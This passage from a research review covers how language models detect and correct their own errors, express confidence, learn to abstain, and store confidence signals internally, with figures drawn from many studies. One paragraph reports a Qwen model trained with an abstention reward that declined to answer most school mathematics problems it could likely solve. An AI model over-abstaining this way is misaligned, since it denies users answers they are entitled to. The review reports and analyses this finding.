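Finally, the questions have to be hard enough to produce many errors. In simulations by Cacioli, a model that withdrew 25 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones was classified as selective 77 percent of the time when the test contained 40 errors, and 99 percent of the time when it contained 150. Getting 150 errors would take nearly 1,900 questions at 92 percent accuracy, the median in the battery, but only 300 at 50 percent accuracy.

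## Finding an error versus fixing it

A model that withdraws a wrong answer avoids a mistake but leaves the question unanswered. To correct itself, the model also has to produce a better answer, which takes ordinary skill at the task. Many studies report only the accuracy after revision, so readers can't tell whether a model failed to find its error or failed to fix it.

### Four steps of self-correction

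Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, show a solution in which Google's PaLM 2 sorts four words alphabetically: "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". In the fourth line of its reasoning, the model loses "hypochlorite". Self-correction would take four steps:

| Step | In the example | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Something in this solution is wrong | Monitoring |
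| Locating | The fourth line lost a word | Monitoring |
| Deciding | Whether to redo the work from that line | Control |
| Producing | A complete list in the right order | Task ability |

Locating an error takes more than monitoring, because checking a line usually means redoing part of the task. A system that detects an error still has to decide whether to revise. In one example, PaLM 2 left out a word in an earlier line, but its last line restored the word and gave the correct order, so a revision could only have left the answer unchanged or made it worse. A system that revises must also choose between the old answer and the new one, which is another control decision.

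### When revision raises accuracy

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, splits the effect of revision into two rates. The recovery rate R is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate H is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses the same pair. If a share A of the first answers is right, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) · R − A · H

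Revision therefore helps only if A is below R/(R + H). Three invented cases, each with 100 questions, show what this means:

| | Perfect detector, weak reviser | Poor detector, easy test | Poor detector, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 80 | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 20 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 20 of 50 |
| Right answers flagged | 0 of 80 | 18 of 90 | 10 of 50 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 2 | 2 | 10 |
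| Right answers spoiled | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Right at the end | 82 | 83 | 55 |

The perfect detector raises the score by only two points because the reviser can solve just one in ten of the problems it missed before. The poor detector flags 40 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones, and the reviser fixes half of the flagged wrong answers and spoils half of the flagged right ones. This detector has a withdraw delta of .20, enough to count as selective in Cacioli's battery. On the easy test it still lowers the score by seven points, because right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one.

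In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the answer key to identify the questions GPT-3.5 had missed, then gave it up to two more attempts at each. On 100 questions that require combining several facts, accuracy rose from 26 to 29 percent, so the model corrected 3 of its 74 errors even though the answer key had identified all of them.

Two Llama models in Zhang's tests show how much starting accuracy matters. Both corrected 35 percent of their wrong answers. Llama 3.1 70B started at 89 percent accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions, changed 5.4 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, and lost 1.1 percentage points overall. Llama 3.1 8B started at 17 percent on school mathematics problems and gained 25.5 points, even though it changed 19.1 percent of its right answers to wrong ones.

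Zhang also trained small classifiers to decide, from the first answer alone, whether the model should revise. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8 percent when it kept every first answer, 72.3 percent when it revised every one, and 86.0 percent when the classifier decided. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about causation, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, and the whole gain disappeared when the classifier decided. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that the test data were independent of the training data.

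### From "cannot" to "under some conditions"

By 2023, several methods appeared to improve language models' reasoning by having the models review it. Huang and colleagues found that some of these methods relied on the answer key to decide when to stop. They removed the key and had each model answer, review its answer, and answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5 to 89.0 percent. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8 to 41.8 percent, probably because the wrong options look plausible and a request to review an answer makes the model more likely to choose another.

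The answer key detects errors and also rules out wrong options. With it, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 percent accuracy on the common-sense questions. Each question has five options, so guessing at random among the remaining ones would fix half of the errors in two attempts and bring accuracy to about 88 percent.

Weak first prompts also made self-correction look more effective than it was. In one earlier study, self-correction raised a model's score from 44 to 67 on a task of writing text that includes given words, but only the later prompts stated the requirements fully. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

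Tyen and colleagues then tested finding errors separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle and asked five models to identify the first faulty line, if there was one. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9 percent of the time, although human annotators without special expertise agreed with one another almost perfectly. Checking line by line also produced more false alarms than judging the whole solution at once, probably because each extra check is another chance to flag a correct line.

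In the test of fixing, PaLM 2 was given the true location of the error. It rewrote the faulty line until the new version differed from the old one, then continued from there. This fixed 18 to 44 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, and spoiled 0 to 11 percent of the right ones. PaLM 2 left faultless solutions unchanged, so it could spoil a right answer only if the solution contained an error. Restarting from a random line fixed 5 to 22 percent of the wrong answers and spoiled 7 to 16 percent of the right ones. Knowing the location helps, but most wrong answers stayed wrong, so finding the error can't be the only obstacle.

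Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the literature up to May 2024. They found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks using only their own prompted feedback. Self-correction did work in three situations:

- The task is unusually easy to check. A list of politicians born in New York, for instance, breaks down into one simple question per name.
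- A reliable outside source, such as a program that runs the model's code, supplies the feedback.
- Developers have trained the model to give or use feedback, often on more than 100,000 examples.

Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was producing feedback, since models could usually revise well once they had reliable feedback. More recent results from *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for using software tools under many constraints, make the claim about revision less certain. When given detailed feedback on their errors, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65 percent of them and OpenAI's o3 only 19 percent.

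### The same error in two places

When a model leaves an error uncorrected, it may be unable to correct it, or it may be able to and not do so. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates the two by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it. If the text claims that 1 + 1 is 3, a model may object when the claim comes from the user and simply end its turn when the claim is its own. The "blind spot" measures the gap:

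blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in own turn) / P(right answer | error in user's message)

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, reached the right answer on trivial questions 99.7 percent of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7 percent when the error was its own, a blind spot of .57.

The benchmark has three sets of errors. The first consists of 286 trivial questions with obviously wrong answers. For the second, GPT-4.1 wrote mistakes into solutions to 1,313 school mathematics problems. The third has 448 harder problems with mistakes a language model actually made. Tsui tested 14 open models with no reasoning mode or with it switched off, and found an average blind spot of 64.5 percent. Adding "Wait" after the model's apparent error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent.

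| Average accuracy of the 14 models | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message | .910 | .881 | .620 |
| Error in the model's own turn | .499 | .183 | .200 |
| Error in own turn, followed by "Wait" | .957 | .796 | .504 |

Models varied widely around the averages. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6 percent of the trivial errors in its own turn without any cue, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4 percent.

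### What "Wait" adds

"Wait" contains no information about where the error is or what the right answer would be, so a model that then finds and fixes the error must already have been able to do both. Of the four steps, the experimenter has taken over only the decision to re-examine the answer. This is good evidence that the model had the ability but did not use it until prompted.

A correction made after the prompt "Wait" is weaker evidence of an unused error signal. The model may have already detected the mistake without correcting it, or it may not have checked until prompted. Its behaviour would be the same in both cases, so Kumaran and colleagues examined the network's internals and found a signal that predicts which errors a model can correct.

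The benchmark also contains only wrong answers, so it can't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one. About half of the trivial questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and a model that switches its answer whenever it reads "Wait" would get all of these right. For a developer who wants to add the word automatically, the rate of such harm matters as much as the recovery rate.

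The two positions differ in more than apparent authorship, because a wrong claim from a user calls for a reply, whereas a model that seems to have finished answering can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate this difference from apparent authorship.

Models have much more trouble correcting errors they really make than inserted ones. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and not corrected, and presented them to the models as the user's. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of cases. Inserted mistakes are often in problems the model could have solved, while its own mistakes come from problems it found difficult. The 64.5 percent figure therefore applies to inserted errors and is a poor guide to how often a cue would let models fix everyday mistakes.

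### Two explanations of the gap

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for chatbots rarely leave in a mistake and its correction. In four common collections of such examples, the median answer contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections written by reasoning models, the median answers contained 30 and 170 correction words.

An experiment supports this account. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76 percent. On school mathematics, its accuracy after an error in its own turn rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent, even though over 98 percent of the examples came from other subjects. But part of the reduction came from the model becoming worse at correcting some of the user's errors, which narrowed the gap without improving self-correction. On the trivial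 questions, its accuracy after an error in the user's turn fell from 79.7 to 67.8 percent.

Tsui also averaged the difference in activations between the two positions and used it to steer the model. Shifting the activations towards their state when the error is in the user's turn raised Llama's accuracy on school mathematics errors in its own turn from 1.9 to 25.8 percent, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly moves the activations in this direction, so it probably works through a different mechanism.

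Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They describe how a small disturbance in the activations changes from one token to the next with a matrix J<sub>t</sub>, and multiply these matrices together to get F. The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the long-run growth factor of a vector under repeated multiplication by F. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then grows or persists instead of fading. A cue such as "Wait" supposedly works if its relative effect on the activations, κ, satisfies

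κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

This theory has serious problems. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word should remove the blind spot in the cases where the theory predicts one. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is vacuous in those cases, and they explain the effect of "Wait" using a ρ of .95, at which their theorem predicts no blind spot. In their proof, they also derive the condition that κ must be below the threshold and then assert the opposite.

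The theory doesn't fit the experiment either. It treats the model's own error as a disturbance that arises during generation and the user's error as fixed text. In Tsui's benchmark, both are fixed text that the experimenter inserted. Petrova and Vejsiu report higher values of ρ for ordinary models than for reasoning models, but the two groups differ in many other ways. The training-data explanation is much better supported because Tsui changed the data and the gap shrank.

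### What changed with reasoning models

Reasoning models do much of their correcting before they answer. In Tsui's tests, their blind spot was small and sometimes negative. Adding "Wait" to DeepSeek-V3's output raised its average accuracy from .567 to .902, close to the .908 of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Much of the reasoning model's advantage on this benchmark therefore seems to come from starting to check for errors.

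*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that 22 to 35 percent of reasoning models' self-corrections begin without any visible error. Ordinary models rarely do this. These doubts have low precision, meaning that reasoning models often question correct steps, but this does little harm if they check the step and carry on.

Asking a reasoning model to revise its finished answer can still either raise or lower its accuracy. In Zhang's tests on school mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B corrected 130 wrong answers and changed 44 correct ones to wrong, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 and changed 31 to wrong. Phi's first answers were already 92 percent correct, which left few to fix. A length limit also cut off about half of its first attempts, so the result may not hold when the model finishes its reasoning.

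### Detection and correction rates

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) measured the steps of self-correction separately on 500 of the more complex school mathematics problems. Li asked the model whether each wrong solution was correct. In separate tests, Li asked the model to verify and correct the solution, with or without a hint about the faulty step.

| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
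|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Detected | 57% | 82% | 10% |
| Corrected without a hint | 17% | 27% | 29% |
| Corrected with a hint | 27% | 15% | 13% |
| Corrected within three rounds | 20% | 68% | 61% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected more errors than it detected. This is possible because a model can solve a problem again and get it right without recognising that its first solution was wrong, so an improved answer doesn't prove monitoring. The detection rates don't prove it either, because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, and a model that called every solution wrong would score 100 percent.

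The models generated these hints themselves, whereas Tyen and colleagues supplied the true error locations. The hints lowered the correction rates of GPT-3.5 and Claude, perhaps because they often pointed to the wrong step. Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8.

Li's main conclusion is that stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors because those errors are "deeper", meaning that they come from misinterpreting the problem rather than from arithmetic. This is plausible but not established. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, the 95 percent interval for the share it corrected runs from 6 to 35 percent, and the models themselves classified the errors. Petrova and Vejsiu cite Li for a curve relating correction to an error's position in the reasoning, but Li's paper has no such curve. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku were already old when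 the study appeared.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested self-correction in newer models without outside feedback. The largest gains came on satisfiability problems, in which a model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula's clauses. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 93.6 percent without changing any right answers to wrong ones, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rose from 97 to 100 percent.

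When Claude Haiku 4.5 revised its answers to difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, it corrected 12.75 percent of all answers and changed 13.25 percent from right to wrong. Only 35 percent had been right at first, so it lost more than a third of its right answers. On expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6 percent and changed 9.3 percent from right to wrong. These results agree with Kamoi and colleagues' view that self-correction works best where checking is easy. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with sampling several independent answers, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

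Newer models can also fail to select which answers to revise. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its average score fell from .99 to .89. In one of Zhang's tests, OLMo-3-7B's replies almost always counted as "keep", so none of its wrong answers became right and none of its right answers became wrong.

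## What training on self-assessment teaches a model

Most of the models described so far had no special training in judging their own answers. A developer can easily provide it by having a model answer thousands of questions, marking the answers and using the marks as training targets. If the model's confidence then follows its accuracy more closely, it may have learned to read a signal about its own state, or it may have learned only which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

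### Predicting accuracy before answering

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The questions covered academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and arithmetic, such as 48213 × 87. The models answered in one forward pass, without written reasoning. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the correct option.

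Yax and colleagues attached a linear probe to the end of a language model and added adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. They trained the probe and adapters together to predict the original model's accuracy on each question before the model answered. They tested the predictions on whole topics held out of training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology.

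Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of .04 with their accuracy on the test questions. After training, the correlation was .73, but this figure came from a probe rather than from stated confidence, so the two aren't directly comparable. Some of the information the probe used may have been in the activations before training. A probe fitted to the unmodified network would show how much the adapters added.

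### Consistent and wrong

To find out what the trained models had learned, Yax and colleagues compared their confidence with a second quantity, output consistency. It measures how far a model concentrates its probability on one option, whichever option that is. For M options with probabilities p<sub>j</sub>,

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub> log p<sub>j</sub>

Four invented cases, in which A is always the correct option, show how consistency and accuracy come apart:

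| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| .97, .01, .01, .01 | .97 | .88 |
| .70, .10, .10, .10 | .70 | .32 |
| .25, .25, .25, .25 | .25 | 0 |
| .01, .97, .01, .01 | .01 | .88 |

The model in the last row picks the same wrong option almost every time. Its consistency equals that of the model in the first row because the formula doesn't use the answer key. Consistency is still a good guide to accuracy for a model that is usually right, since most of its consistent answers are correct.

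After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions, its confidence on new medical topics correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (.94) than with their accuracy (.81). Its confidence was high on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below .25, the level expected from guessing, although its true accuracy was often near zero. In Fleming and Daw's first-order model, confidence has a similar floor.

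### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (.99) than with consistency (.84). The held-out topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, which closely resembles the training topics of harder multiplication and easy addition. Yax and colleagues suspected that this similarity mattered more than the subject, so they tested every trained model on all five test sets (the academic and arithmetic questions each came in versions with four and ten options).

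| Training questions | Test questions | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic or medical | −.14 |
| Academic or medical | All five sets | −.13 |

When a model was trained on arithmetic, its confidence tracked its accuracy on arithmetic and its consistency on other tasks. Across individual test questions, the less similar in meaning a question was to the nearest training questions, the closer confidence came to consistency rather than accuracy (r = .49 over 38,581 questions).

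Consistency tracking also emerged earlier in training than accuracy tracking. On academic and medical questions, the models later learned to predict accuracy almost perfectly for their training questions, but this didn't carry over to new topics. Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge of one's own state, and accuracy tracking to what an outsider could learn by watching someone's results. The comparison is apt, though the only evidence that accuracy tracking extends to new questions comes from arithmetic, where every problem has the same form.

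When Yax and colleagues retrained the models with the probe halfway through the network, it still tracked consistency. That information is therefore available well before the output, so a probe doesn't need to read it from the vector that produces the answer, as one at the end of the network could. The preference for accuracy on arithmetic shrank from +.27 to +.02. Accuracy tracking may need information from later layers, but the adapters also had only half the network's layers to work with.

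Training can teach a model to flag its confident errors on questions much like those in its training set. On other questions, a model that always gives the same wrong answer, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia, will still tend to predict that it is right, though these are the errors where a warning would be most useful. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors itself, since a firmly held false belief can produce the same internal signal as a true one. Their experiment can't establish this, because the models predicted whether they would be right without reasoning or seeing an answer. In Kumaran and colleagues' tests, Gemma recognised some of its wrong answers after writing them.

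### A monitor with nothing to control

With the adapters in place, the models could no longer answer questions. A developer could run the network once with the adapters for an estimate and once without them for an answer, but ordinary software would have to control what happens when the estimate is low. Because the answering model never receives the estimate, the experiment produces metacognitive monitoring without metacognitive control.

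Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state a confidence alongside their answers. They sampled several answers to each question, took the most common one and measured how often it came up. The target confidence was the share of correct answers among those with the same level of agreement. For GPT-4.1-mini, AUROC rose by .17 on new questions in the subjects used for training and by .05 on other subjects, while accuracy hardly changed.

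These targets could not teach a model to spot confident errors. If unanimous answers are right 80 percent of the time, every unanimous answer gets a target of about .80, whether it is right or wrong. Steyvers and colleagues also trained the model on the raw agreement scores. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones equally well, and only its calibration was worse, as expected if marking answers right or wrong only relabeled the agreement scale.

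Their other finding makes it doubtful that training produced a general ability to self-assess. Models that learned to rate single answers became no better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to get right, and training on that choice didn't improve the ratings. Training on both tasks improved GPT-4.1-mini at both, but it left Llama worse at comparisons than training on comparisons alone did.

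### Rewarding confidence that matches the model's own samples

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, used rewards instead of example answers. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. The model attaches a confidence c to each sentence. The main reward is for "faithfulness", meaning that c is close to g, the degree to which the model's other sampled answers agree with the sentence. A much smaller reward compares the confidence with a, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer of one sentence, these two rewards add up to

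12 · [1 − (c − g)²] + [1 − (c − a)²]

The further rewards for correct answers and proper formatting don't depend on c, the model's stated confidence. The rewards that do depend on c mainly train the model to report how consistent its answers are, with a slight correction for whether they are true. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, g is 1 and a is 0, and the sum is highest at c = 12/13. Even a model that could detect its errors perfectly would get the highest reward by stating about 92 percent confidence in an answer it had identified as wrong.

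The metacognitive feedback comes from a further question, in which the model rates how well its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. If F is this rating and G is the share of sentences whose confidence was within .10 of the sampled value, then

Z = 1 − (F − G)²

When an answer is more faithful than the group's average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. For example, if half the sentences match and the model's rating is .9, Z is .84 and the multiplier is 1.84. With a perfectly accurate rating of .5, the multiplier would be 2.

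Liu and colleagues measured faithfulness on ten sets of questions, using a scale on which 1 is perfect:

| | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .60 | .77 | .84 |
| Qwen3-8B | .54 | .51 | .83 |
| Qwen3-4B | .54 | .76 | .83 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | .52 | .75 | .82 |

The feedback added .07 for three of the models. The headline gain of "up to 63%" comes from Qwen3-8B, for which ordinary reinforcement learning failed. The reinforcement learning used only one set of questions, PopQA, but in an earlier training stage the models had seen examples from all ten sets with the right confidence filled in. This weakens the evidence for generalisation. Without the earlier stage, Qwen3-8B averaged only about .69.

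Z rose during training. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of better self-assessment, but Z could also rise because more of the model's sentences matched, even if its ratings never changed. For example, a model that always rates itself .9 has a Z of .64 when 30 percent of its sentences match and a Z of 1 when 90 percent do.

Liu and colleagues report no measure of abstention or revision in their main results. They say only that better faithfulness may support more reliable abstention, and their examples show why it need not. When asked who produced the film *Compliance*, the trained Llama named Sophia Lin in one sample, Magnolia Pictures in another and Oscilloscope Laboratories in a third. Each answer included an expression of doubt, which a second model had written from the trained model's confidence number. The doubt is useful to a reader, but the model still guessed each time instead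 of abstaining.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also directly reward the decision to answer or abstain. A common scheme, used in the TruthRL method, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. As *TIAR* (2026) points out, abstaining then scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is below .5. If abstaining earns s points instead, this threshold becomes (1 + s)/2. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains a separate model for each penalty size, with thresholds as high as .95.

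Training can push abstention too far in either direction. *KARL* (2026) reports that a simple right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention, while the three-way reward made it rise rapidly early in training as accuracy fell. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, offer an explanation. If "I don't know" earns b points and a right answer earns r, the outcome depends largely on whether the model's average success rate times r exceeds b. They tested a small Qwen model that solved 70 percent of its school mathematics problems. When the reward for answering was too low, the model answered at most 20 percent of them. It had probably been solving many of the others reliably, so the reward seems to have made it less likely to answer problems in general, rather than just the doubtful ones.

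A better signal, a stricter threshold for answering and better answers can each reduce errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separate these effects by comparing methods that answer the same share of questions. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong before training. After training, it abstains on 30 questions, 24 of which it previously got wrong. On the other 70, it corrects four more errors than it introduces, which leaves 40 − 24 − 4 = 12 errors. The 24 out of 30 measures how well it chooses when to abstain, and the net gain of four measures how much its answers improved.

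They applied this to TruthRL with three models and three sets of factual questions. On average, the original models had got 84.3 percent of the questions on which the trained models abstained wrong. When the original models' least certain answers were withheld instead, 59.5 percent of the withheld answers were wrong if certainty was measured by average log-probability, and 84.6 percent if it was measured by agreement in meaning among several sampled answers. The original models' samples could therefore already be used to decide when to abstain about as well as the trained models did. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

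After training, the model can act on such a signal without software that compares several samples. Training therefore strengthened the link between monitoring and control, but there is no evidence that it produced a better signal than the best one already available. Training also did not simply move the threshold for answering. Zhang and colleagues changed the reward for abstaining from −.5 to +.5, which should have raised the break-even probability of a correct answer from .25 to .75. In eight of nine cases, however, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards tested.

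Training a model on thresholds stated in the prompt doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold. The model didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't been trained on, and adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose, but its decisions still didn't match the rule closely enough to pass a predefined test.

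When outside software applies the threshold, raising it can only reduce the number of answers. Zhang and colleagues trained models only for accuracy and used a probe to choose which answers to withhold. The error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same share of questions answered. But such a system still depends on good estimates of how likely each answer is to be correct. When Moon calibrated a model's P(True) on one set of trivia questions and applied a threshold of .75 to another, the result was worse than telling the model that it could reply "I abstain".

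## Inside the model: where confidence and error signals are stored

A language model's rating of its confidence in an answer doesn't show when the network computed it or from what information. In two linked studies, researchers at Google DeepMind looked for the rating's source in the activations of Gemma 3 27B. The first, from March 2026, traces the signal behind verbal confidence. The second, from April 2026, tests whether the same signal helps the model recognise and correct its mistakes.

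### Computed on request or stored in advance

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues compare two ways a model might produce a confidence rating. It might assess its answer only when the prompt asks for a rating, or it might form a confidence signal while processing the answer, store it in the activations at the answer's tokens, and retrieve it when asked for a rating.

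The order of the prompt makes it possible to tell these apart. The prompt gave a trivia question, Gemma's own earlier answer and a newline, which is a separate token. It then asked for one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended with a colon, after which Gemma had to write the rating. Because attention reaches only backwards, the activations at the newline can contain information about the question and the answer but not about the request, so any confidence signal there must have formed without the request.

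The experiment shows that a signal forms when Gemma reads its answer, before any explicit request for a rating. Kumaran and colleagues go slightly further and describe the signal as arising automatically while the model generates its answer. But pasting an answer into a new prompt reproduces the original activations only if the text before the answer is also the same, and here it was different. The original prompt put the rating instructions before the question, while the later one began by telling Gemma that it would see an answer it had given before. That opening also hints that some kind of review may follow.

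### Five interventions at the newline

Kumaran and colleagues first intervened with activation steering. They averaged the newline's activations over 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain", did the same for 25 it had rated "No chance", and took the difference. All 50 answers were right, so the difference couldn't just reflect whether an answer was right. Adding it to the newline's activations on other questions raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. This worked best at layers 21 to 25 of the network's 62. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, which suggests that the signal reaches the colon later. Steering at the token right after the newline had no effect.

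Activation patching damages a computation and then restores one piece of it. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the input embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. This left Gemma with no usable information about its answer, and its confidence ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the newline alone, in layer 25, recovered 24 percent of the lost confidence. Restoring those at the next token recovered nothing. The newline can therefore carry part of the signal by itself, but other positions must carry much of it too.

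Noising leaves the answer intact and replaces the activations at one position with an uninformative average, here taken over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers. Doing this at the newline partly disrupted the confidence ratings, so they depend on that position to some extent.

These results don't rule out that the newline stores the content of the answer and later layers work out a rating from it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues swapped newline activations between questions of similar length. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the ratings of high-confidence answers, and activations from a high-confidence answer raised the ratings of low-confidence answers. Activations from an answer with similar confidence changed ratings much less. All of these swaps bring in content from an unrelated question, so the difference in their effects must come from confidence.

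The last method, attention blocking, sets the attention weights between chosen positions to zero. It shows the route the information takes. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, the results were:

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon reading the question and answer | About 10%, no more than in a control |
| Final colon reading the newline | Up to about 21%, at layers 30 to 36 |
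| Newline reading the answer | About 20%, at layers 22 to 28 |

Information about confidence thus passes from the answer to the newline, and from there to the colon. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't compute the rating on request, but they show only that it doesn't compute the rating at the colon. The tokens of the request lie between the newline and the colon and can also attend to the answer, so the model could compute the rating there.

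With the full-length prompt, which had more than a hundred such tokens, blocking attention from the colon to the newline had no effect. Blocking attention from all later tokens to the answer changed 70 percent of the ratings, compared with 40 percent when the newline alone could still attend to it. The newline passes on much of the relevant information, but the tokens after it also seem to use the answer directly. Kumaran and colleagues call stored confidence the dominant route, though not the only one, but "an important route" would be a safer description.

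A general worry about such experiments is that unnatural activations may disturb the network in ways unrelated to confidence. Kumaran and colleagues report that their interventions stayed within the natural range, but this is not quite true of the stronger steering. The steered activations had a cosine similarity of about .992 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction, while most pairs of ordinary questions scored at least .998. Their control is a better defence, because equally large changes at the token after the newline did not affect the ratings.

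The newline after an answer may be just one of several places where models summarise earlier text, with confidence as part of the summary. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models gather information about sentiment at commas and full stops, which have no sentiment of their own. When irrelevant text separated a phrase about someone's preferences from the end of the passage, the full stops mattered as much as the phrase itself.

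### What the stored signal adds to log-probabilities

Gemma's verbal confidence does not appear to be just a readout of its token probabilities, which predict it poorly. Kumaran and colleagues tried six summaries of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last token. Together these explained 10 percent of the variance in Gemma's confidence ratings. Adding the newline's activations at layer 40 explained a further 38 percent. For comparison, Gemma's ratings of the same answers under a different prompt explained 40 percent.

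This is good evidence that verbal confidence draws on more than the probability of the chosen words. It is weaker evidence that verbal confidence draws on more than the process that chose them, because all six summaries ignore the rival answers. The summaries would be the same whether a model gave "Canberra" a probability of .5 and "Sydney" .4, or gave "Canberra" .5 and spread the rest over many alternatives. Zhang and colleagues compared methods for withholding answers and found that agreement among several samples, which does take rivals into account, identified wrong answers far better than average log-probability did.

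In a later study, *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, the same group (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) gave models simple choices about images, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast, and measured the difference between the models' scores for the two possible answers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, answers with a larger difference were more likely to be right, even among images of equal difficulty. When the model was wrong, the difference shrank as the evidence in the image became stronger, as an ideal first-order observer's confidence would. In complex visual reasoning, the scores still predicted correctness, but the full pattern did not hold.

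Experiments at the position just before the answer give better evidence that the rating comes from a separate evaluation. The activations there produce the answer's first token, so if the rating simply reused the signals that selected the answer, interfering with those activations should change the rating. Steering, patching and noising them did not affect Gemma's ratings. The network could still recover similar information later by comparing the finished answer with the question, but that would be a new computation.

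### Asking Gemma to check its answers

In the April study, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, the prompt for checking Gemma's answer contained the question, the answer and a newline, then asked for a verdict of "Y" or "N". A final prompt gave Gemma the question, its answer and its verdict, and asked for the correct answer. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B.

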